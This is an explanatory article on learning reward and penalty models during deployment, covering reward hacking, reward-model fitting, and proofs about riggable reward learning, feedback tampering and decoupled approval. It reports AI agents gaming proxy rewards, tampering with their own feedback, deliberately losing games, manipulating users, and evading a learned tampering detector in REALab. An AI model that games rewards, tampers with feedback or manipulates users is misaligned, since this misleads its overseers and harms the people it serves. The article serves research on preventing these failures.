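# Learning reward and penalty models for AI systems during deployment

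## What it means to learn a reward or penalty from deployment

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, a reward function gives its behaviour a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers can write the reward function by hand or fit it to human judgements, usually before training begins. To learn a reward or penalty from deployment, they instead put the system to use, gather evidence about how it behaves and how people react, and revise the reward function before they train the system again. This lets them correct faults that nobody foresaw. It also means that the system's own behaviour helps determine the reward function used in later training.

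### Policies, rollouts and two kinds of reward

Reinforcement learning trains a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a response. A *rollout*, also called a trajectory, is one recorded run of the policy, such as a single response, a long conversation or a whole game. The *true reward* is what the designers or users want from the rollout. Usually nobody can observe it directly, so training uses a *proxy reward* instead, which is a written or learned score.

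The standard illustration of the gap between proxy and true rewards comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The true reward was a quick finish. The proxy reward was the game's score, which gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and drove the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

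*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The specification includes the training environment as well as the reward, so the term covers a simulated robot that exploits a physics bug to slide along the ground when it should walk. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the narrower term *reward hacking* for cases where optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. The circling boat fits both definitions, because the faulty part of its specification was the reward itself. A related term, *overoptimization*, means continuing to train after a higher proxy reward no longer means a higher true reward.

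Papers use "reward hacking" and related terms loosely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) groups specification gaming, overoptimization and several other terms as synonyms or near-synonyms of reward hacking. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) first equates specification gaming with reward hacking, then lists it as one of six kinds of reward hacking.

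Designers usually fix a flawed reward by watching the agent misbehave and editing the reward by hand. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) set out to automate this laborious process in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. A more basic problem is that a reward has to cover what the agent should avoid as well as what it should do. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out that manual changes miss every side effect that the designer neither foresaw nor observed.

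### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Judging a result is often easier than writing a formula for it. A *reward model* turns such judgements into a score. For language models, developers commonly sample two responses to the same prompt, ask a person which is better, and repeat this over many prompts. They then add a small output layer to a language model so that it returns one number for a prompt and response, and train it so that its numbers agree with people's choices as closely as possible.

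The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects the numbers to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give even odds, and a score gap of 1 means a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) presents the fitting as maximum likelihood, in which developers look for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice they minimize the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the person's actual choice. A wrong prediction made with high confidence therefore raises the average far more than one made with a probability near 50%.

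The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A score of 4 means nothing on its own, and a reward model can rank two responses correctly without showing that both are unacceptable. The formula also treats disagreement between people as noise around a single scale. If half the users want short answers and half want long ones, the fitted score is a compromise that may suit neither group.

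Records from real use seldom come as neat pairs for comparison. Users press a thumbs-down button, correct a draft, complain or leave. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers can instead fit a classifier to yes-or-no labels or a regression to numerical ratings. Both methods give the score an absolute meaning that comparisons cannot supply, but that meaning depends on what the label measures. A thumbs-up shows that a user was pleased, which may not be what the designers wanted to know.

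A fitted reward is still a proxy, and policies can exploit it. Krakovna and colleagues' survey of specification gaming includes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. People judged its attempts through a camera, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it were grasping the object.

### Learned penalties and the KL penalty

Sometimes an existing reward works well apart from one bad habit. Developers can then keep it and subtract a term:

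r′ = r − λc

Here, r is the reward already in use. The penalty function c measures how much of the unwanted behaviour a rollout contains. The positive weight λ (lambda) sets how many points of reward to subtract for each unit of that behaviour. The result, r′, is the corrected reward for the next round of training.

In the boat race, r would be the game's points and c could count hits on targets that the boat had already knocked over in the same run. Extra laps of the lagoon then lower the boat's net reward if λ is larger than the value of a target, but still raise it if λ is smaller. A programmer could write this c after watching one recording. Nobody can write an equally simple count for flattery or invented citations, so c has to come from data. People label recorded conversations, and developers fit a classifier that returns the probability that a new rollout shows the penalized behaviour.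 Alternatively, developers use a *judge*, a model that decides whether a rollout shows that behaviour.

The weight λ can change which response scores higher. Suppose a response with a made-up citation has r = 3.0 and c = 0.9, and an honest response has r = 2.5 and c = 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the corrected scores are 2.55 and 2.45, so the response with the made-up citation still scores higher. With λ = 1, they are 2.1 and 2.4, so the honest response scores higher. But raising λ further magnifies every false alarm in c and widens the advantage of any form of making up citations that c fails to detect.

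The *KL penalty* looks similar on paper:

r′ = r − λ · KL(current policy, reference policy)

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. The reference policy is normally the model as it stood before this stage of training. Lambert reports that most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback use this penalty as of 2026. The penalty is large when the current policy gives high probability to responses that the reference policy would almost never produce, whether or not those responses are good. It penalizes an improvement and a new exploit equally if they are equally improbable under the reference policy, and it does not penalize a bad habit that the reference policy already had. The KL penalty is useful because it keeps the policy near the kind of response on which the reward model was accurate.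 Learning c requires evidence about behaviour, while a KL penalty requires only the probabilities from two models, and developers can use both.

### The deployment loop

The full procedure is a cycle.

1. Developers deploy a policy to all users or to a small share of them.
2. They record rollouts, together with users' ratings, edits, complaints and interventions.
3. People or judges label a sample of the records. They may choose the better of two rollouts, or mark whether a rollout shows the behaviour in question. Some labels come directly from users' reactions.
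4. Developers refit the reward model or the penalty function, often on old and new labels together.
5. They retrain the policy on the refitted reward, commonly with a KL penalty.
6. They check the new policy against evidence that played no part in the refit, such as fresh human judgements or a trial with a few users. The refitted reward cannot do this job, since a policy that exploits it will score well on it.
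7. They redeploy, and the new policy produces the next set of records.

The records contain only the current policy's behavior. Retraining can bring out a fault that no earlier policy showed and that the existing labels therefore don't cover, so the cycle of collecting labels and retraining has to be repeated. Much research on this cycle simulates product use in a laboratory training loop, without deploying anything. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, for example, generate their preference labels with a Bradley-Terry model instead of asking human judges.

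Developers also have to decide how often to refit the reward model. In the standard recipe, they fit it once, on responses from the starting model, and freeze it while the policy trains. This uses the fewest resources and is the easiest to inspect.

Others pause training at intervals to update the reward model, with or without new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) keeps the original comparisons but gives more weight to a comparison when the current policy is more likely than the starting model to produce its two responses.

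A third arrangement refits the reward almost continuously while the policy is training. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model that researchers keep adapting to the newest policy's responses. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), the reward comes from a discriminator, a model that separates the policy's current responses from example responses, and the main method refits it as the policy changes. The main obstacle is the computation required. Ackermann and colleagues call it computationally infeasible to retrain their reward model after every policy update. The discriminator in the imitation work uses only eight features and presumably takes much less computation to refit. A product with heavy traffic could keep a similar pace using its users' reactions. But frequent refitting leaves less time for checks and makes progress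 harder to measure, because scores from two separately fitted reward models may not be on the same scale.

### Why a fixed reward model fails

Suppose people compare answers of 100 to 300 words, and the longer answer is usually better. A reward model fitted to their choices may learn to reward length. This does little harm while the policy writes answers of similar length. But training the policy on this score makes its answers longer, and soon the reward model is scoring answers of 2,000 words, which the comparisons didn't cover. The policy no longer writes the kind of answers on which the reward model was accurate, even though the reward model itself hasn't changed.

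Ackermann and colleagues state the problem exactly. Let L₁(θ) be the average error of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs of responses from the starting policy, and Lᵢ(θ) its average error on pairs from the policy at training step i. A single fit at the beginning aims for θ°, the parameters that minimize L₁. Training at step i needs θ*, the parameters that minimize Lᵢ. By definition

Lᵢ(θ°) ≥ Lᵢ(θ*)

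and the two sides are typically equal only at the first step. Collecting more comparisons from the starting policy does not help, because they bring the fit closer to θ° when the policy now needs θ*. The argument assumes that no setting of the parameters reproduces human judgement exactly, which is realistic. A model that could reproduce it exactly, with enough varied data, would stay accurate however far the policy moved.

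Optimization makes the shift worse than random drift would. Wang and colleagues describe strong optimization as pushing the policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered. The reward model will underrate some unfamiliar responses and overrate others, and training reinforces the ones it overrates, so the policy is most likely to reach the errors that matter most. What users ask for also shifts in real use. Liu and colleagues warn that reward models can lose accuracy when the subject or difficulty of the queries changes, and they count maintenance after deployment among the drawbacks of using one.

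Refitting on current behaviour addresses the shift directly, but the new fit starts to go out of date as soon as training resumes. It also reproduces any errors in the feedback. If people believe that the hovering hand is grasping the object, more labels from the same camera will repeat the mistake. Wang and colleagues propose that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. During deployment, the system may also change the people who supply the labels. In their account of specification gaming, Krakovna and colleagues describe a hypothetical traffic system that could earn a high reward by giving useful directions, or by nudging users to prefer destinations that are easier to reach.

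### What each kind of evidence can establish

Proofs give the most general conclusions because a theorem covers every system that meets its assumptions, including systems that nobody has built. A theorem can also show that some guarantee is impossible. Whether a particular product meets the assumptions has to be checked separately. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if a given set of policies contains two that the rewards rank in opposite orders. Whether hacking is possible can therefore depend on which policies are in the set, and the definition doesn't establish how likely ordinary training is to find two such policies.

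Hacking is easiest to measure in experiments where the researchers know the true reward. In a simulator, they write the true reward themselves and hide it from the training process. For language models, they often use a *gold reward model*, a large model that stands in for human judgement, and train a smaller proxy model on its preference labels. They can then plot both scores during training and see where they diverge. These experiments are less realistic because labels computed from a known reward lack much of what makes human feedback difficult. People tire, disagree, and can be fooled or persuaded.

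Studies of user feedback can show what people reward with a click or a rating, and how a policy behaves after training on those signals. They have no true reward to compare against, so any claim that users were misled or badly served needs a separate measure, such as expert review or the users' own later judgment. Many of these studies also simulate the users, which makes them closer to laboratory experiments than to observations of a product.

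Company reports are the only direct evidence that the whole cycle can run with real users and real consequences. A controlled trial that gives two versions to randomly chosen groups can show that a change affected a measured outcome, such as how often users accept a suggestion, but that outcome is a proxy. The company also decides what to measure and publish, and it often changes several things at once, so a report can document a failure without isolating its cause.

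## Proofs about agents that can influence their own reward learning

Developers fit a deployed policy's next reward from records the policy itself produces, so the policy can sometimes raise its score more easily by changing what those records show than by doing its job better. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out when a reward-maximizing agent gains by doing this. The agent learns its reward function and maximizes it during a single run in the world. The evidence consists of theorems and a small simulated grid, with no human feedback.

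### Learning a reward and choosing one

The agent takes an action a₁, receives an observation o₁, and continues for n rounds. The full record is its history, hₙ = a₁o₁…aₙoₙ, and a reward function R gives every complete history a number. A *learning process*, written ρ (rho), is any rule that turns a complete history into probabilities over reward functions:

P(R | hₙ, ρ)

This definition is broad enough to cover both inference from users' answers and a rule under which the right reward is whatever the agent has written on a slip of paper. Armstrong and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that distinguish discovering a reward from choosing one.

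Their stronger condition refers to the environment μ (mu), which fixes how likely each observation is after each action. The agent does not know μ and starts with a prior ξ (xi), a set of probabilities over possible environments. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if some fixed rule η (eta) assigns reward functions to environments in such a way that, for every history,

P(R | hₙ, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | hₙ, ξ)

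The environment alone determines which reward is correct, and the history is only evidence about the environment. The agent's actions can affect how quickly it learns the correct reward, but not which reward is correct.

The weaker condition concerns averages. Let e(hₙ) = Σ_R P(R | hₙ, ρ) · R, which is the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities at the end of the run. A process is *unriggable* if, from any earlier point hₘ, the expected value of this average,

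Σ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) · e(hₙ),

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is *riggable*, and the agent can push the expected result towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because nobody can expect honest evidence about a fixed fact to move their beliefs in a direction they already know. The reverse can fail.

### The child who asks a parent

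Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks either the mother or the father, hears "banker" or "doctor", and adopts the matching reward function without further question. The banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1, whichever parent the child asked. The learning rule stays the same throughout the example, and only the child's prior changes.

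Suppose the child knows that the parents agree, and thinks they are equally likely to both say "banker" or both say "doctor". The process is then uninfluenceable, because the rule η assigns the banker reward to one world and the doctor reward to the other, and asking either parent reveals which world the child lives in.

Now suppose the parents answer independently, so that each of the four combinations of answers has probability 1/4. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of ending up with the banker reward is 1/2, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, which can be proved using only the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", it becomes certain of the banker reward while this world is still possible, so η would have to give this world the banker reward with probability 1. By the same reasoning,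 if the child asks the father and hears "doctor", η would have to give this world the doctor reward with probability 1, and no η can do both. The choice of parent determines the reward in this world, and the process is unriggable only because the child does not know in advance what each parent will say.

Once the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. Asking the mother leads to 10 and asking the father leads to 1, so the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong's earlier blog post, *Reward function learning* (2018), points out that an unriggable process can become riggable merely because the agent has learned more. During deployment, a feedback process that a system cannot steer in its first week may become steerable once the system has learned which users rate generously.

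An agent can also completely reverse its goal when the learning process is unriggable. Suppose an agent is about to play chess, and a coin flip will decide its side. On heads it plays white and receives 1 if white wins. On tails it plays black and receives 1 unless white wins. Before the flip, the agent may swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each reward function has probability 1/2 with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent receives 1 whenever it loses, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so it swaps the reward functions and deliberately loses.

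### What the theorems establish

The agent in these proofs maximizes its score under whichever reward function the process ends up with. The earlier example of the child who knows that the parents disagree shows where this can lead, if asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both reward functions.

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff under the banker reward | 9 | 10 |
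| Payoff under the doctor reward | 0 | 1 |
| Reward function the child ends up with | banker | doctor |
| Score that counts | 9 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 point under either reward function. The agent asks the mother anyway, because it compares 9 points under the banker reward function with 1 point under the doctor reward function. Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*, which means that under every reward function the learning process could return, every possible outcome of the chosen policy is worse than every possible outcome of some alternative.

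Their Proposition 6 rules out such sacrifices when the process is unriggable. Suppose the optimal policy sacrificed reward relative to an alternative. Then each reward function would have a threshold above the optimal policy's best outcome and below the alternative's worst. On average over the reward functions the process might return, the alternative would score above the average threshold and the optimal policy below it. In an unriggable process, both policies lead to the same expected reward function, so the average threshold is the same for both. The alternative would then have the higher value, contradicting the assumption that the other policy is optimal.

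A process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes the agent sacrifice reward with certainty (Theorem 7). A relabelling replaces each reward function with another, preserves weighted averages, and does not change the rest of the learning rule. Relabelling an unriggable process leaves it unriggable, so one direction follows from Proposition 6. The proof of the other direction starts with a riggable process in which action A leads to one expected reward function and action B to a different one. These can be relabelled so that the function reached through A gives 1 after A and 2 after B, and the function reached through B gives −1 after A and 0 after B. Action B is now better by 1 under both functions, but the agent still takes A because it receives a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B.

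Many riggable processes cause no sacrifice, which is consistent with the theorem, but only because of their particular payoffs. Developers who are still learning the reward function don't know those payoffs.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Theorem 4 is a partial converse. For every unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one, usually over a larger set of environments, that makes the same predictions about observations and gives the same expected reward function after each history. The optimal behaviour is therefore the same under both. Their proof uses the set of all deterministic environments, in which every sequence of actions has fixed results. This set is usually much larger than the set of histories, which leaves many ways to assign reward functions to the environments. They build the assignment one round at a time. Because the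 original process is unriggable, the changes in the expected reward function after any action average to zero over the possible observations, so each round can add its changes without undoing the earlier ones.

The constructed rewards can be odd, as the case of parents who answer independently shows. More than one rule η would work there, and Armstrong and colleagues give one as an illustration. In the world where both parents say "banker", the reward is 3/2 of the banker reward minus 1/2 of the doctor reward, which comes to 14.5. In the world where both say "doctor", it is 3/2 of the doctor reward minus 1/2 of the banker reward, or −3.5. In the two mixed worlds, it is half of each, or 5.5. A child who hears "banker" from the mother has even odds of 14.5 and 5.5, which average 10, as in the original process. But nobody meant the child to get −3.5 when both parents recommend medicine. Theorem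 4 is about averages and does not make an unriggable process safe. The chess agent still loses its games on purpose, and the matching uninfluenceable process for chess has to include worlds in which the coin would have landed differently if the agent had swapped.

### The gridworld runs

Armstrong and colleagues then trained agents on a 4-by-3 grid. The father stands one square west of the start and the mother two squares east. Money lies one square north and is worth 10 under the banker reward, and a stethoscope lies one square south and is worth 1 under the doctor reward. Each turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward under both functions. An agent that asks neither parent keeps an even mixture of the two reward functions. The researchers trained the agents with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error, and ran it 1,000 times in each setting.

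They compared this standard agent with a *counterfactual agent*, whose reward function is whatever the mother would say if the agent walked over to her. They treated the mother's answer as correct when scoring both agents.

When the agents knew that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the counterfactual agent went straight to the money and earned 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. The standard agent also knew the mother's answer but walked to her first, because under its rule it could get the banker reward only after she had spoken. Walking to her and then to the money took five turns, so it earned 9.5. This is a sacrifice with certainty, since going straight to the money is better under both reward functions.

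The standard agent did far worse when it knew that both parents would say "doctor". Asking either of them would have committed it to a reward function that gives at most 1. Asking neither kept the even mixture of reward functions, under which the money is worth 5 instead of 10. The agent therefore went straight to the money and scored a nominal 4.9. Its true score was −0.1 under the doctor reward, which both parents would have confirmed. The counterfactual agent fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

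In the unriggable setting, where all four combinations of answers were equally likely, the standard agent asked the father because he stands closer. The trip takes three turns, so it earned 9.7 after "banker" and 0.7 after "doctor", a nominal average of 5.2. Its true score depends on what the mother would have said:

- both parents say "banker": 9.7
- both say "doctor": 0.7
- the father says "banker" and the mother "doctor": −0.3, because the agent collects money that is worth nothing
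- the father says "doctor" and the mother "banker": −0.3, because it collects a stethoscope that is worth nothing

The average is (9.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3) / 4 = 2.45. The counterfactual agent made the longer trip to the mother and earned 5.0. When the parents were certain to agree, both agents asked the father and earned 5.2.

The figure of 2.45 depends on treating the mother as right. If the father were right, the standard agent's 5.2 would be its true score, and the agent that consults the mother would average (9.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5) / 4 = 2.25. The other two comparisons do not depend on this choice in the same way, because in one the standard agent wastes turns under either reward function, and in the other it avoids a question that both parents would answer identically.

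### Counterfactual rewards

The counterfactual agent is one example of a general remedy, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximize the reward written in an envelope an hour ago, its learning process is uninfluenceable. If it is told to maximize the reward that will be in the envelope an hour from now, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write the note itself. If it is told to maximize the reward that people would have written had they never switched it on, the process is uninfluenceable again. Although the agent can still write its own note, that note is no evidence of what people would have written.

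In symbols, developers choose a fixed default policy π₀ and define

P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(hₙ | π₀, μ) · P(R | hₙ, ρ)

For each possible environment, the agent works out which histories the default policy would have produced and which rewards the original learning process would have inferred from them. This turns any learning process into an uninfluenceable one.

Making a learning process uninfluenceable does not make it a good one. In his 2018 post, Armstrong warned that "ask the infant" is as uninfluenceable as "ask the adult", and so is finding out what the adult wants and doing the opposite. A process that never learns is also uninfluenceable. If it always returned "count the user's smiles", the agent could not alter that reward function, but it could gain a lot of reward by drugging the user.

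Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, modelled people whose reward functions can change. They examined a related proposal, in which developers score the system by the preferences that the person would have had without it. In one example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has the ambition to be a poet above all else. Left alone, he would never pursue it, and if an assistant pushed him into it, he would come to hate the life. Without the assistant, Derek would still have the ambition, so the assistant scores well by pushing him into poetry even though this makes him miserable. Carroll and colleagues add that this approach forgoes systems that help people to reach better preferences than they would have reached alone.

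Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process humans can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. To make a process unriggable or uninfluenceable, developers have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". But the deployment loop exists because developers can't settle everything in advance. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether an "almost unriggable" compromise could be easier to specify and modify. In his post, Armstrong went further and accepted that a little rigging might be worth accepting to get other good qualities.

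### Feedback tampering in causal diagrams

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) approached the same problem in terms of cause and effect. It distinguishes the intended reward function from the one implemented in the system at a given moment, which users can update. *Feedback tampering* occurs when the agent inappropriately influences how people train or update the implemented function.

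Each design is drawn as a causal influence diagram, a graph with nodes for the agent's decisions, its rewards and other relevant variables, and arrows showing what can affect what. An agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions through that variable to a reward. Such a chain does not prove that the incentive exists, because the effect along it may be zero.

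In the running example, the agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards it for rocks. Walking past the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. A standard agent, which maximizes the total reward it will observe, uses the tiles to make both rewarding and collects both.

One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, even if that function later changes. The result depends on how the agent predicts its own future actions. If it expects a later reward function to govern them, it gains by preventing the correction, so it stays away from the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though its current reward function will govern all its future actions, it gains nothing by blocking or causing the correction. In the example, this update-ignoring agent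 neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds.

The guarantee for the update-ignoring agent requires two assumptions. The implemented reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and the reward for a state must depend only on that state, not on which reward function is in force when the agent reaches it. Everitt and colleagues note that the first assumption could fail if an agent changed its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. For the agent that anticipates updates, they also assume that the reward function carries no information about how the world will change. Even with this assumption, they prove only that the agent's sole possible incentive to influence its reward function is to preserve it.

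One of the two uninfluenceable designs they also analyse treats users' data as evidence about the intended reward. Under similar assumptions, this agent's only motive for affecting the data is to make it more informative. That is often welcome, but it could lead the agent to interrogate people by force. The designers also have to supply a formula for how likely each piece of feedback is under each possible reward, because the agent can't learn it from data when nobody ever observes the intended reward. If the formula is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as noise.

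Counterfactual learning does not need this formula, but the agent may ignore a real correction if people would not have made it under the default policy. Corrections after deployment are often of this kind. For example, people complain about invented citations because the system invented some, and they would not have complained if a harmless default policy had been running.

### Decoupled approval

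*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) changes the training algorithm so that an action cannot improve its own feedback. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, and the supervisor scores the other, called the query. Training then adjusts the policy using the query's score. The supervisor judges the query's overall merit, including its long-term consequences, so the agent needs to maximize only the next score.

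Suppose a policy works half the time and the other half presses a button that adds 10 to the next recorded score. The supervisor's honest scores are 1 for working and 0 for pressing. In standard training, each action receives its own recorded score, so working receives 1, pressing receives 10, and training reinforces pressing. With decoupling, the action carried out is a button press half the time regardless of which action the query is about, so the button adds an average of 5 to both scores. The score for working then averages 6 and the score for pressing averages 5, which preserves working's 1-point lead.

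The general proof is short. Write δ for the honest score of query k and c for the distortion caused by the action carried out. The expected update to the policy is

E[(δ + c) · ∇log π(k)] = E[δ · ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)]

The distortion separates into its own term because the two actions are independent. The last factor is always zero, since the action probabilities sum to 1 however the policy changes. This leaves the update that honest feedback would have given. Uesato and colleagues also prove that a Q-learning version converges on the supervisor's ranking of the actions.

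The proof assumes that any tampering adds the same amount to the score of every query in a given state, which the paper describes as too strong an assumption for many real settings. It fails for what the paper calls self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only of queries about themselves. An example would be a system persuading users that persuasion is good for them. The proof also assumes that supervisors can judge actions that nobody has carried out.

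The experiments used REALab, a simulated 3D world in which the agent collects apples and the distance between two movable blocks stores its feedback. The agent can tamper with this feedback by pushing the blocks. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, so no person gave feedback.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
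| Standard, with a learned penalty for tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained directly on the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

With policy gradients, decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. Each figure averages only two training runs, though the researchers saw little variation between runs except in the standard agents. Decoupling worked even though REALab does not strictly satisfy the proof's assumption. Uesato and colleagues suspect that self-aggrandizing actions do little harm as long as the policy rarely selects them, but they have not proved this.

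To build the learned penalty, the researchers trained a network to recognize tampering from labelled examples. They subtracted its output from the reward and ended any episode in which its confidence that tampering had occurred exceeded 50%. The network detected every episode of tampering by a standard agent that was not used in its training. But an agent trained against the penalty learned to spin between the blocks and move each one a little at a time, and it tampered without being detected in 46% of episodes.

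### Systems that do not plan across reward updates

The agent in Armstrong and colleagues' proofs knows how its learning process works and chooses a policy for its effect on the final reward function. In standard language model training, the reward model stays frozen while the policy trains, so the current round rewards a response only for its current score, even if the response also makes next month's labels more lenient. Such a policy resembles the update-ignoring agent, which has no incentive to tamper with later updates. Everitt and colleagues modelled agents that learn while they act. They expect many of their results to carry over to training in separate phases, but they did not work out the details.

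A commenter on Armstrong's 2018 post objected that rigging is a serious problem only if the agent models how its actions change the feedback people are likely to give. The commenter suggested that developers could separate learning about values from acting in the world, and have the system follow its best current guess while it stays open to correction. Armstrong replied that the two can't be cleanly separated, because asking people what they prefer also leads them to form new preferences. People need this process because their preferences are incomplete and contradictory, but a system could also use it to manipulate them. The commenter then proposed a scorekeeper designed so that, by its own predictions, no series of questions would shift its estimates on average. Armstrong pointed out that this was his own definition of unriggable.

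Uesato and colleagues have a different reservation about proofs that assume an agent maximizes a known quantity. They trained two versions of their Q-learning algorithm on the same feedback, and the version that does not correct for how often the agent queries each action can converge on tampering. What an algorithm ends up optimizing therefore depends on more than the feedback function, so a proof about ideal maximizers may not describe a particular training run.

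An agent that doesn't plan ahead can also have reason to influence people, if doing so raises its reward immediately. The approval-trained agents in REALab looked only one step ahead. They did not go out of their way to tamper with the blocks, but they did tamper when their route to the apples passed close by. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that chooses clickbait because it maximizes the next click. A longer horizon would help in this case, because the system would then account for the later loss of trust. They apply similar reasoning to language models. People compare responses after reading them, so even within a single round of training they may prefer a response that flatters them or hides information. Other researchers have tested this possibility by training models to please simulated users.

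Longer horizons also create incentives to influence users. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first step −100 and each later step +100, so influencing him yields a net gain from the third step onward. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple worlds in which a person's reward function can change once and never change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than any policy could achieve without it, a long enough horizon makes causing the change optimal.

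Some proposals would make deployed systems more like the agents in the proofs. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a plan to fine-tune the reward function based on users' satisfaction while the agent is still learning, and argues that the plan will not work.

Refitting the reward model does not necessarily undo past influence, whether or not the system had an incentive to exert it. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob, once he believes the conspiracies, will ask for more of them. His new labels would accurately reflect what he now wants, so a reward model fitted to them would keep him believing the conspiracies.

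## Proofs about how accurate a learned reward or penalty must be

Even if the feedback is honest and the system cannot influence it, the learned reward will differ from the true reward because developers fit it to a limited number of labels. Whether the difference matters depends on which policies training can reach, and a low average error on past rollouts does not show that the difference is harmless.

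### When a pair of rewards is hackable

Write J₁(π) for the average total proxy reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) for its average total true reward. In symbols, the definition of hackable rewards by Skalse and colleagues requires the given set of policies to contain π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are *unhackable* on a set of policies if the set contains no pair π and π′ for which changing from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

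Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. Suppose the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. Across the eight possible combinations of rooms, switching to one with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward, so the pair of rewards is unhackable. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning just the attic gets a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but a lower true reward (1 versus 2).

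The first proxy is safe only because the robot is limited to eight options. If it could also toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, that policy would have an average proxy reward of 0.5 and an average true reward of 0.5. Cleaning the kitchen every time has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem generalizes this to any policy set that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy that differs from it by small changes in its action probabilities. On such a set, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same value. The set of all policies meets this condition. So does the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy reward, so excluding policies that score badly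 does not avoid the result.

The proof is short for policies that may toss a coin once at the start to choose which of two plans to follow. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. A mixture of these two policies rises steadily in value under both rewards as the probability of following the best one goes from 0 to 1. Any policy π therefore has the same value as the mixture at some probability α under the first reward and at some probability β under the second. If α and β differed, the mixture with a probability halfway between them would be better than π under one reward and worse under the other, which would make the pair hackable. So α equals β for every policy, and both rewards rank the policies in the same order.

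However, Skalse and colleagues prove that with a finite set of policies that do not all behave identically, every reward forms an unhackable pair with some other reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The theorems cover environments with finitely many states and actions. A neural network also can't necessarily vary each action probability independently, so the set of policies it can represent may not contain an open set.

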